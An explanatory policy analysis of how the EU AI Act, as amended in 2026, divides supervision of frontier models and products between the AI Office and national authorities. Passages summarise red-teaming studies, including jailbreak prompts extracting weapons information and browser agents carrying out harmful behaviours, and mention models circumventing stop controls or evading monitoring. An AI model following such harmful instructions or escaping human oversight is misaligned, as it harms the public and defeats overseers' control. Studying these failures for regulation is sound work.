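# Whether one supervisor for AI models and products strengthens oversight of frontier AI risks in the EU

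## Who supervises frontier AI models and the products built on them in the EU?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with authorities in the 27 Member States. The Commission's AI Office was already the only supervisor of general-purpose models under the Act. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also made it the only supervisor under the Act of most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore now oversees both the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and most of the products their developers build on them.

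People disagree about whether having one supervisor for AI models and products helps with frontier risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. The disagreement depends heavily on which products the law moved to the AI Office, which ones it left with national authorities, and when there are rules to enforce.

### Models and systems

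The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks competently, and developers can build it into many products. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system because it combines a model with a chat window, and in practice also filters, standing instructions and perhaps a search tool. The Act has no category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. But an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and some form of interface, so both sets of rules apply.

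The "provider" of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work, such as an employer that screens applicants with software it has bought.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, and a provider can contest the classification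 by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones.

The Act regulates AI systems mostly according to their use. It bans some practices outright and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, including risk management, logging and human oversight. It also sets transparency rules for chatbots and systems that generate content. Other systems have no specific duties. When the Commission first proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group.

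One company often provides both a model and a system built on it because the model is the expensive part. After paying to train it, a laboratory can sell other firms access to it and also use it in its own products, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT. On the Commission's reading, a company that keeps a model in-house still places it on the EU market, and so counts as its provider, if the model is essential to a product or service that the company sells there.

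A firm that adapts someone else's model normally remains only the provider of its own system. The Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which roughly means the adaptation used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few adaptations reach that level today. If one did, the firm's chatbot would become a system built on the firm's own model, and on the wording of the law the chatbot's supervisor would change too.

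### The supervisors

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It also draws up guidelines and codes of practice. For the products it supervises, it has the powers of a national authority, including inspections and fines. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

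At national level, market surveillance authorities supervise AI products after they go on sale. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Each Member State must name at least one and may have several, because the Act gives some sectors, such as finance and law enforcement, their own authority. A separate "notifying authority" in each country approves the private or public testing bodies that examine certain high-risk systems before sale. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 Member States.

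The European AI Board connects the two levels. It has one representative per Member State, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, as observers. The Board advises and coordinates, but it cannot investigate companies or overrule the AI Office or a national authority. A scientific panel of independent experts also supports the AI Office and can alert it to models that may pose systemic risk.

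### What Article 75(1) covers

Under Article 75(1) of the 2024 text of the Act, the AI Office had the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same provider supplied both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. National authorities remained responsible in all other cases (Recital 161).

The current text, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 75* page on 27 July 2026, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems. This means that no other authority can take parallel action under the same law.

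The same-provider rule covers a system built on a general-purpose model when one provider developed both. It now also applies when the model and system providers belong to the same "undertaking", the EU's term for a single economic unit that may consist of several companies. Without that addition, a corporate group could have trained a model in one subsidiary and sold a chatbot built on it through another, and national authorities would have supervised the chatbot.

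The other group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU which the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office supervises these systems regardless of who trained the model, and even if they don't use a general-purpose model. For example, it supervises an assistant inside a designated social network even if the network rents the model from someone else. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against these services, and the legislators made the risk assessments and audits under that law the "first point of entry" for examining the AI inside them.

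Four exceptions return systems to national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU's existing product-safety laws, which Annex I of the Act lists, such as medical devices, lifts and toys;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity (point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses);
- systems that law-enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions themselves provide, so far as they fall under Article 74(6), the Act's rule on supervision in the financial sector;
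- systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III).

The last exception covers only part of point 8. That point also includes systems meant to influence elections or voting, which the AI Office still supervises if the model's own provider makes them. The exceptions apply only to the same-provider rule, and the text does not extend them to very large platforms and search engines.

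The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) included only one of the exceptions, the one for Annex I products. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, added the other three and the wording on undertakings. The final text therefore applies more broadly to corporate groups than the Commission proposed, and less broadly to sectors that have their own supervisors.

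The AI Office supervises a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers, so a product within the AI Office's remit can still have two supervisors, one for the company that makes it and one for the school, employer or hospital that uses it. A national authority that suspects the maker of breaking the Act cannot enforce the Act against it, but can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

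### Five products

The AI Office supervises the underlying general-purpose model in all five cases below, but the supervisor of the company behind the product varies.

| Product | Supervisor of its provider | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own chatbot | AI Office | One provider for model and system |
| Another firm's chatbot on the same model | National market surveillance authority | Different providers |
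| A medical device that contains the model | National authority for medical devices | Annex I exception |
| A recruitment tool made by the model's provider | AI Office | One provider, and no exception for employment |
| A bank's own credit scorer | National financial supervisor | Exception for financial institutions |

The two chatbots have different supervisors, even though they may behave almost identically because the same model produces their answers. The AI Office would supervise the second chatbot instead if the other firm were a sister company of the laboratory or put its chatbot inside a very large platform.

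A laboratory that built a diagnostic device on its own model would still be supervised by the national authority for medical devices, because the exception depends on the kind of product, not on who trained the model.

The change matters most in practice for the recruitment tool. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, which carry the Act's heaviest product duties, and none of the four exceptions mentions employment. The tool's position was less clear before the change. In its *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), answers given to Member States on 1 December 2025, the Commission described the 2024 rule as one about "general-purpose" systems from the same provider, and presented the extension to all of that provider's systems as a clarification. A tool that only ranks job applicants, unlike a chatbot, is not a general-purpose system.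 The employer that runs the tool remains under national supervision.

National authorities supervise the bank's credit scorer whether the bank builds it on another company's model or its own. Most banks would use another company's model, so the same-provider rule would not apply. A bank that had trained a general-purpose model itself would fall under the exception, which covers only systems that financial institutions provide. If a laboratory sold a ready-made credit scorer under its own name, the AI Office would, as the rules are worded, supervise the laboratory, and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank that used it.

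### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general start date of 2 August. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the AI Office's exclusive competence over products and the related powers began on 2 August. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models began the same day. Those rules had formally bound providers since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts all versions that a provider derives from one large training run as the same model, so a release with a new name can still benefit from this delay.

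The new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They cover general chatbots and image generators as well as purpose-built "nudification" apps. A provider breaks the ban if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The older prohibitions, including those on manipulation and social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Generative systems already on the market before August 2026 also had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

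The high-risk duties start much later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products such as medical devices. Legislators postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively because technical standards were late and many national authorities did not yet exist. The European Commission confirmed in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a further set of answers to Member States dated 15 December, that no system legally counts as high-risk until the new dates arrive. Systems already on the market when the duties start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

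In December 2026 the AI Office is already the only supervisor of a laboratory's recruitment tool, but for another year it can enforce only the prohibitions and the transparency rules against that tool. It can enforce the model rules against the same laboratory now.

### The official reasons

Recital 161 of the 2024 AI Act puts a model and its provider's own system under one supervisor to avoid overlapping competences. *Recital 162* gives a different reason for the Commission to supervise models, which is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". The Commission later extended that reasoning to products.

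The main reasons given in the 2025 proposal were stronger governance, a clearer role for the AI Office and, for large platforms, coherence with the Digital Services Act. The Commission gave more concrete reasons two days later in its slides for Member States, *Digital Omnibus* (2025). It said the two-tier arrangement, in which national authorities oversaw systems and the AI Office oversaw models, caused difficulty when a system was built on a general-purpose model. It added that such products were multiplying, AI agents were developing quickly, and there was a "lack of technical experts". It expected joint supervision to reduce exchanges of information between levels of government, make application of the rules more coherent, and let the AI Office reuse what it had learned from supervising models. In its questions and answers, the Commission said developers of these models and systems would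 also face less "governance fragmentation". It also expected 53 full-time posts in Brussels to do work that would otherwise take an estimated 117 across the Member States.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Instead, it set out its reasoning and the estimated savings in a staff working document.

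The recitals of the final law give mostly the same reasons. In recital 31, the European Union's legislators justified the AI Office's wider competence by "coherence, clarity and effectiveness", and by the reach and impact of the systems concerned. They justified the exceptions by pointing to specific sectoral supervision. For platforms and search engines, they cited the potential for "complex and large societal harms" in recital 32. Under recital 33, the AI Office has the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority for the products it supervises.

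None of these recitals mentions frontier risks by name. The official reasons for joint supervision are administrative. It would reduce overlap, bring scarce experts together and give the rules a single interpretation. Supporters who expect joint supervision to help against dangerous capabilities also assume that what the AI Office learns about a model will lead it to act against a product. The Commission came closest to this argument when it remarked on reusing expertise from model supervision.

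Critics object that a single supervisor inside the Commission, which also wants a competitive European AI industry, may be easier for companies or political leaders to turn towards their own interests and away from the public's. They also object that exclusive competence leaves no national authority able to step in under the Act when the AI Office overlooks a problem or decides not to pursue it. And they expect weaker local scrutiny, since an office in Brussels may know less than a national authority about how people in a given country, language or sector use a product and how it harms them.

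## Can findings about a model be used to enforce the rules on a product?

The main argument for joint supervision is that what the AI Office learns about a model will help it act against products that contain the model. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The AI Office learns something important about the model.
2. The finding bears on a duty that the product must meet.
3. The law allows the AI Office to use the information in a case about the product.
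4. The finding still holds for the finished product, after the company has added filters, instructions and tools.

If any of these premises is false, the AI Office can know a great deal about a model and still have no case against the chatbot. How hard the premises are to satisfy depends on how the finding is used. As a lead, it only has to give the AI Office "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, the Act's threshold for opening a product investigation. As evidence, it has to support a formal decision that the company can challenge before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

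### What the AI Office can learn about a model

Much of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they meet their duties. A company that signs its safety and security chapter gives the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains how the company assessed large-scale risks and which safeguards it chose. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the AI Office expects a company that hasn't signed to comply with the Code's chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

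The AI Office receives the reports early and without having to ask, but they are of limited use in product cases. The company writes them itself, and they concentrate on the four risks that the Code tells every signatory to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They probably contain little about whether a model ranks job applicants fairly, for example.

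Article 91, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission demand the documentation that a model provider has to keep, and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, which matters if the AI Office later wants to use the information for another purpose. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request, and the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send one on its behalf.

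Mätzler reports that the first requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

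The AI Office's strongest power is evaluation, in which it or outside experts test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board. A concern about a product is therefore not enough to justify evaluating the underlying model, and the AI Office must connect that concern to one of the provider's legal obligations or to a systemic risk.

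The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, and give evaluators broad access. The Commission can ask for access through an API, the channel through which other software sends requests to a model, and for the source code and the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model. Its access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, presumably because a company that saw the test questions could prepare its model for them.

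Outside experts can run an evaluation for the Commission, which may pick them from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider, among other things, any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

These powers are wide, but most are still untested. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the other available measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing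 power and test results. If the AI Office relies mostly on company reports, it will learn mainly what the companies already measured and chose to write down. That might be enough for a lead, but it is a weak basis for a contested case unless a report contains an admission.

### Whether the finding bears on a product duty

A finding about a model helps enforce the rules on a product only if the product's maker has a duty on the same point. Product makers have few such duties until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

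The duty to mark AI-generated images as artificial shows how this depends on a product's design. If a laboratory builds an invisible watermark into its image model, testing the model largely settles whether the laboratory's app complies. If the app adds the mark to the file afterwards, the same test is irrelevant, even though the duty is the same.

Findings about a model will be more useful for enforcing the high-risk duties. In recital 37 of the 2026 amendments, EU legislators describe these duties as addressing bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, and vulnerability to attack. Evaluators routinely measure all of these in models. From December 2027, evidence that a model scores identical CVs differently when the applicant's name changes would be directly relevant to whether the laboratory's own recruitment tool complies.

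If the rules impose no relevant duty on the product, even a solid finding about the model cannot support enforcement against the product. The AI Office then has to act on the model under the model rules.

### Whether the law allows reuse

No provision of the Act expressly allows or forbids the AI Office to use information from a model case in a product case. The Act is probably best read as allowing this within limits, but a company would have respectable arguments against that reading.

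The company would first object that the AI Office obtained the findings for a different purpose. A request under Article 91 or Article 92 must state its purpose. The Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), also lets authorities request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. On a strict reading, test results that the AI Office requested to check a model's documentation can be used only for that check.

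Under the procedural regulation for EU competition law, which the Commission also enforces, the Commission may generally use information only for the purpose for which it acquired it. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use what it obtained in an inspection for purposes other than those in the inspection order, but that it could open a new inquiry to verify or supplement something it had happened to find.

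The AI Act's wording is looser than that. Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects with its product powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This allows use for the purposes of the whole Act, not just the individual case, so the AI Office can use product information in a model case. The clause does not cover the use of model information in a product case, because it applies only to information collected with the product powers. Still, it would be strange if legislators had let product information be used freely in model cases but meant to block the reverse without mentioning it.

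Two other provisions support the same reading. Article 91 refers to the provider's compliance "with this Regulation", not only with the chapter on models, and here the same company provides both the model and the product. Article 75(3), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office must then, within 30 days, hand over what it considers relevant. The Act therefore already allows for the use of model information in product cases. It would be odd if a national authority could use such information but the AI Office, which holds it, could not.

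A company's lawyers would argue the opposite. They'd say Article 75(3) exists because reuse needs an express legal basis, and the legislators created one only for national authorities and only for high-risk systems. They could also cite recital 33 of the 2026 amendments, which bars the AI Office from relying on a related general power to avoid the specific conditions on its product powers. The recital covers powers the AI Office takes over from national authorities, so it doesn't strictly apply to the model rules, but the concern is similar. Model evaluations can give the AI Office access to weights and internal systems, and a company could object if the AI Office used that access to build a product case without the safeguards that apply to product investigations.

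Neither procedural regulation settles whether findings about a model can be used to enforce the rules on a product. The one on model evaluations has no clause on the Commission's reuse of its findings, but it allows the company to use documents from the Commission's file only in that case and in related proceedings under the Act.

The Commission published a draft of the counterpart for product cases for comment on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a ten-page text on how companies may see the evidence, how the Commission protects business secrets, and how long it has to impose and collect fines. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for fines, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission's summary of the draft lists access to the file, procedural safeguards and limitation periods, but does not mention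 reuse. The comments summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) do not address reuse either. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supported the safeguards and asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation before the end of 2026.

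The AI Office can avoid most of the uncertainty by opening a product investigation based on the model finding, then requesting the same documents again under its product powers and stating the new purpose. This is close to what the Court allowed in *Dow Benelux*. The procedure adds some weeks or months, and the company learns what the AI Office is looking for. If the AI Office already suspects the product when it first writes to the company, it could state both purposes from the start.

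Asking again works best when one company makes both the model and the product, since the secrets in the file are its own. When a very large online platform rents its model from another company, a case against the platform might rest on the developer's confidential documents, which the platform has a right to see in order to defend itself. Under the draft regulation, as Rijo reports it, outside advisers would see the file instead of the platform's own staff. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, because the developer may still not want a customer's lawyers and experts reading its test results.

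Another restriction applies to platforms. Much of what the Commission knows about them comes from the Digital Services Act, and recital 32 of the 2026 amendments allows information obtained under that act or the AI Act to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The 2025 proposal had seemed less restrictive. A working paper on it, on the website of the Council of the European Union, described cooperation as "ensured" because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which enforces both laws. A platform under suspicion has little reason to agree, and without its agreement the AI Office would again have to ask for the information itself.

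### Why a product can behave differently from its model

People usually use an AI model as part of a product. When someone types a request into a chatbot, the product usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that the user doesn't see. Filters may check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The model may also use tools, such as a search engine, a photo editor or a web browser. The company can change any of these parts without retraining the model, and often does.

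Filters can make a product much safer than the model it uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without two trained filters, one on its inputs and one on its outputs. They used 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time against the filtered version. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by almost 24%. An evaluator who tested only the unfiltered model would have overestimated the filtered version's failure rate about twentyfold.

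A model that passes safety tests in a chat window can still be unsafe in a product that gives it tools. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), Kumar et al. gave language models control of a web browser and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours. Models that refused harmful instructions in a chat window often followed them as browser agents. Under adversarial testing, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and one running on o1-preview attempted 63.

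Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are out of date. Anthropic was also testing its own defence, against prompts that its researchers had generated. But the gaps between model and product results are so large, and in opposite directions, that it would be unwise to infer a product's behaviour from a model test. A bad result for the model is a reason to test the product, but a good result doesn't make that test unnecessary.

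Findings about a model don't automatically apply to a product built on it, which weakens the usual argument for joint supervision. This suggests a better argument, that one supervisor could compare the two. Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. If the office also has grounds to evaluate the model, it can run the same tests on the model and the product and see which part of the product stops the harmful output or lets it through. It would then know whether the product depends on a single filter that the company could weaken in the next update.

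### A worked example: the ban on non-consensual intimate images

The new ban on intimate images made without consent involves all four premises. Suppose a laboratory has a model with systemic risk that can create and edit images, and sells its own app that uses the model but is not meant for sexual images.

The AI Office could ask the laboratory how it cleaned its training data, how it trained the model to refuse, and what its own tests showed. An evaluation is harder to justify, because none of the ordinary duties of model providers requires a model to refuse such requests. The AI Office would therefore have to rely on its power to investigate systemic risks. The EU's legislators wrote in recital 11 of the 2026 amendments that these systems threaten fundamental rights and "enable abuse at scale", which would help the AI Office argue that the risk is systemic. If the model were outside the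 systemic-risk class, the AI Office could evaluate it only if Article 92 were read broadly enough to treat the ban as one of the provider's obligations. If that reading failed, it would have to test the app instead.

Since the app is not meant for such images, the laboratory breaks the ban only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the app and the app lacks reasonable safeguards. The first condition depends on the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities", and output that takes significant technical modification does not count. Training, architecture and capabilities are largely facts about the model, so this is one of the few product rules to which a finding about the model is directly relevant. A laboratory whose own tests had shown the model producing such images could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. But the capability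 alone is not a breach, and Recital 12 expressly leaves companies free to develop it.

The laboratory's test results would give the AI Office reasonable grounds to suspect that the app breaks the rules. The Office could then open a product investigation, order the laboratory to keep all relevant data, and request the results again. A "simple request" would not oblige the laboratory to answer, though the laboratory could be fined for a false answer. A formal decision would oblige it to answer, but it could challenge the decision in court. Since the documents and secrets belong to the laboratory, the AI Office would face few obstacles to using the results this way.

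A finding about the model is not enough to check the finished app, because most of the safeguards Recital 12 gives as examples lie outside the model.

| Safeguards in recital 12 | Where they usually sit | Would a test of the model alone cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning, refusal training | The model | Yes |
| Safe prompt design, output controls, checks on requests, content filters | The app | No |
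| Usage restrictions, abuse detection, handling of reports from the public | The company's day-to-day operations | No |

The app might block every prohibited image the model can make, in which case the provider has probably complied. Or the model might refuse plain requests in a test while a photo-editing function in the app lets the same output through. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A test on a single day cannot establish whether it does, so the AI Office would need records of what the provider did after it received reports.

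Testing for compliance with the related ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime, because making such material is illegal. Recital 13 accepts legitimate compliance testing, but only where national law provides a defence for it. The AI Office and its experts would have to check whether the country where they worked provided one.

If the AI Office concluded that the laboratory had broken the ban, it would first send the laboratory preliminary findings. The laboratory could defend itself or offer commitments, which the AI Office could make binding instead of continuing the case. Otherwise, the AI Office could order changes and impose a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It would have to publish the decision and name the company.

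The Commission's guidelines on the ban may still change, as they are a draft open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news article. Hopefully the final version will explain what counts as reproducible output and how much weight a test of the model carries.

### From complaints back to the model

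The same case can also start with the product, and this may become the more common route because victims find out about an image rather than how the model was trained. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now has online tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The Office can use its investigative powers in response to a complaint even before it formally opens a case.

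Suppose a few hundred people report that the laboratory's app has produced intimate images of them. The AI Office tests the app, confirms the reports, and then has to find out why it happened. If an update switched off a filter, the cause lies in the app and the case can end there. If the filter was working as designed but the model kept producing images that the filter didn't recognise, the cause lies at least partly in the model, and other products that use the same model may have the same problem.

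The rules on reuse are clearer for applying product information to a model than for the reverse, since Article 75a(8) permits the AI Office to use product information for any purpose under the Act. It could send the laboratory new questions under Article 91, and evaluate the model if the answers were insufficient or the scale of the abuse suggested a systemic risk. An earlier clean result would not prevent this, because the European Commission's regulation on evaluations allows the Commission to reopen a closed model case if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risks have changed significantly. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping the model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

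Complaints would be particularly useful as a check on the laboratory's own report. The laboratory may have written, in good faith, that its safeguards made this kind of abuse rare. A few hundred confirmed cases would reveal an error that reading the report could not. This partly answers the objection that the AI Office depends on what companies declare about themselves, but only for harms that people notice and report. Victims can recognise an intimate image of themselves, but they are much less likely to notice that a chatbot has helped a stranger plan an attack.

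The route back to the model works less well if the model is outside the systemic-risk class. Its provider has no general duty to make the model safe, so the AI Office could at most ask whether the laboratory had given other firms accurate information about the model's limits. It could still order the laboratory to fix its app, but the laboratory could comply by improving the app's filter and leaving the model unchanged. That would protect only the people who appear in images from that app. Image tools that other firms had built on the same model would stay as they were, and those firms' national authorities would have to start again with each of them.

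## Which frontier risks do the product rules reach?

The ban on non-consensual intimate images gives the AI Office a clear product duty to enforce, but legislators did not write it to address frontier risks. Power over products can help against weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control only where a product's provider has a duty related to those dangers, and in most cases the provider has none.

The Act's definitions largely explain this. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and model providers must assess and reduce such risks. The Code of Practice keeps the same division. Signatories to its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree that it concerns providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". They also agree to consider the software in which a model will foreseeably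 run, because it affects how well safeguards work. But this duty still falls on the model's provider, and the AI Office could enforce it without the 2026 change to its powers over products.

### The four risks

Under the Code, every signatory must assess the same four risks and is also expected to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

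The product rules (the prohibitions, transparency duties and high-risk requirements) contain nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including biometrics, employment, migration and the courts, but none covers weapons, biology or chemistry. If an AI developer's chatbot gave someone real help with a biological weapon, the AI Office could ask whether the developer had done enough to reduce its model's risks, but it would have no product rule to enforce.

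The product rules cover some cyberattack risk, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks on themselves. A recruitment tool must resist attempts to manipulate its rankings, but Article 15 does not stop a chatbot from helping a user break into a hospital's network. The Act also treats AI safety components in electricity or water supply as high-risk, which may protect some likely targets, but national authorities supervise those components.

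The product duty closest to loss of control is human oversight under Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can monitor them, override their output and stop them. The Code defines loss of control more broadly, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A stop button helps with part of this, provided the system does not circumvent it. But the duty depends on the use, so it will cover software that ranks job applicants and leave out a coding agent with access to a company's servers, even though losing control of the agent could do far more damage.

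Harmful manipulation is the exception. Article 5(1)(a), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social circumstances. Both bans cover any product, whether or not its underlying model has systemic risk. The maximum fine for breaching the model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaching the bans.

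Even here the overlap is incomplete. The Code covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that slightly shifted the opinions of millions of voters might seriously damage an election without causing provable significant harm to any person or group. Tools that providers intend to influence votes will be high-risk, but a general chatbot is not intended for that. The transparency rules require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI system, which makes some deception harder but does not restrict open persuasion.

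| Risk named in the Code | Duties on a laboratory's general chatbot | Extra duties on high-risk products from December 2027 | What can the AI Office enforce against the chatbot's maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None | None | Model duty only |
| Cyberattack | None | Security of the product itself | Model duty only |
| Loss of control | None | Human oversight | Model duty only |
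| Harmful manipulation | Prohibitions; disclosure that it is AI | Full requirements for tools meant to influence votes | Model duty and product duty |

The table is for a chatbot that runs on a model with systemic risk. Some AI falls outside both sets of duties. A specialised model for designing proteins can't perform a wide range of tasks, so it is not a general-purpose model, and no entry in Annex III covers it. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk class also falls outside both sets of duties for three of the four risks.

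### Why a general chatbot has few product duties

Whether a product is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A laboratory that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and answering questions has not stated a high-risk use.

An employer might still use the chatbot to rank job applicants. Article 25 can then make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The high-risk duties move to the employer. Because the employer did not develop the model, a national authority supervises the high-risk system, while the AI Office continues to supervise the chatbot.

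Foreseeable misuse doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to consider such misuse only for systems that are already high-risk. A laboratory will therefore have to plan for misuse of its recruitment tool but will have no equivalent product duty for its much more capable chatbot.

The 2024 Act gives supervisors limited power to act on danger alone, without a specific breach. Under Article 79, authorities can examine a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the test is whether it meets the Act's requirements, and few of those apply to a general chatbot. Article 82 allows action against a system that complies and is still dangerous, but only if the Act classes it as high-risk.

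The Commission cannot close this gap by itself, because Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed. A category for products that could help with weapons would need new legislation. The intimate-image ban might be a model for such a law, because it can apply whatever the provider intended. Legislators could write a similar rule for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Recital 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Commission already has to keep the list of prohibitions under review.

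Austria has argued that a general-purpose AI system cannot, by definition, be high-risk. The definitions partly support this, since a high-risk system has a particular intended purpose and a general-purpose system can serve many. If Austria is right, the AI Office will never enforce a high-risk duty against an AI lab's general-purpose chatbot.

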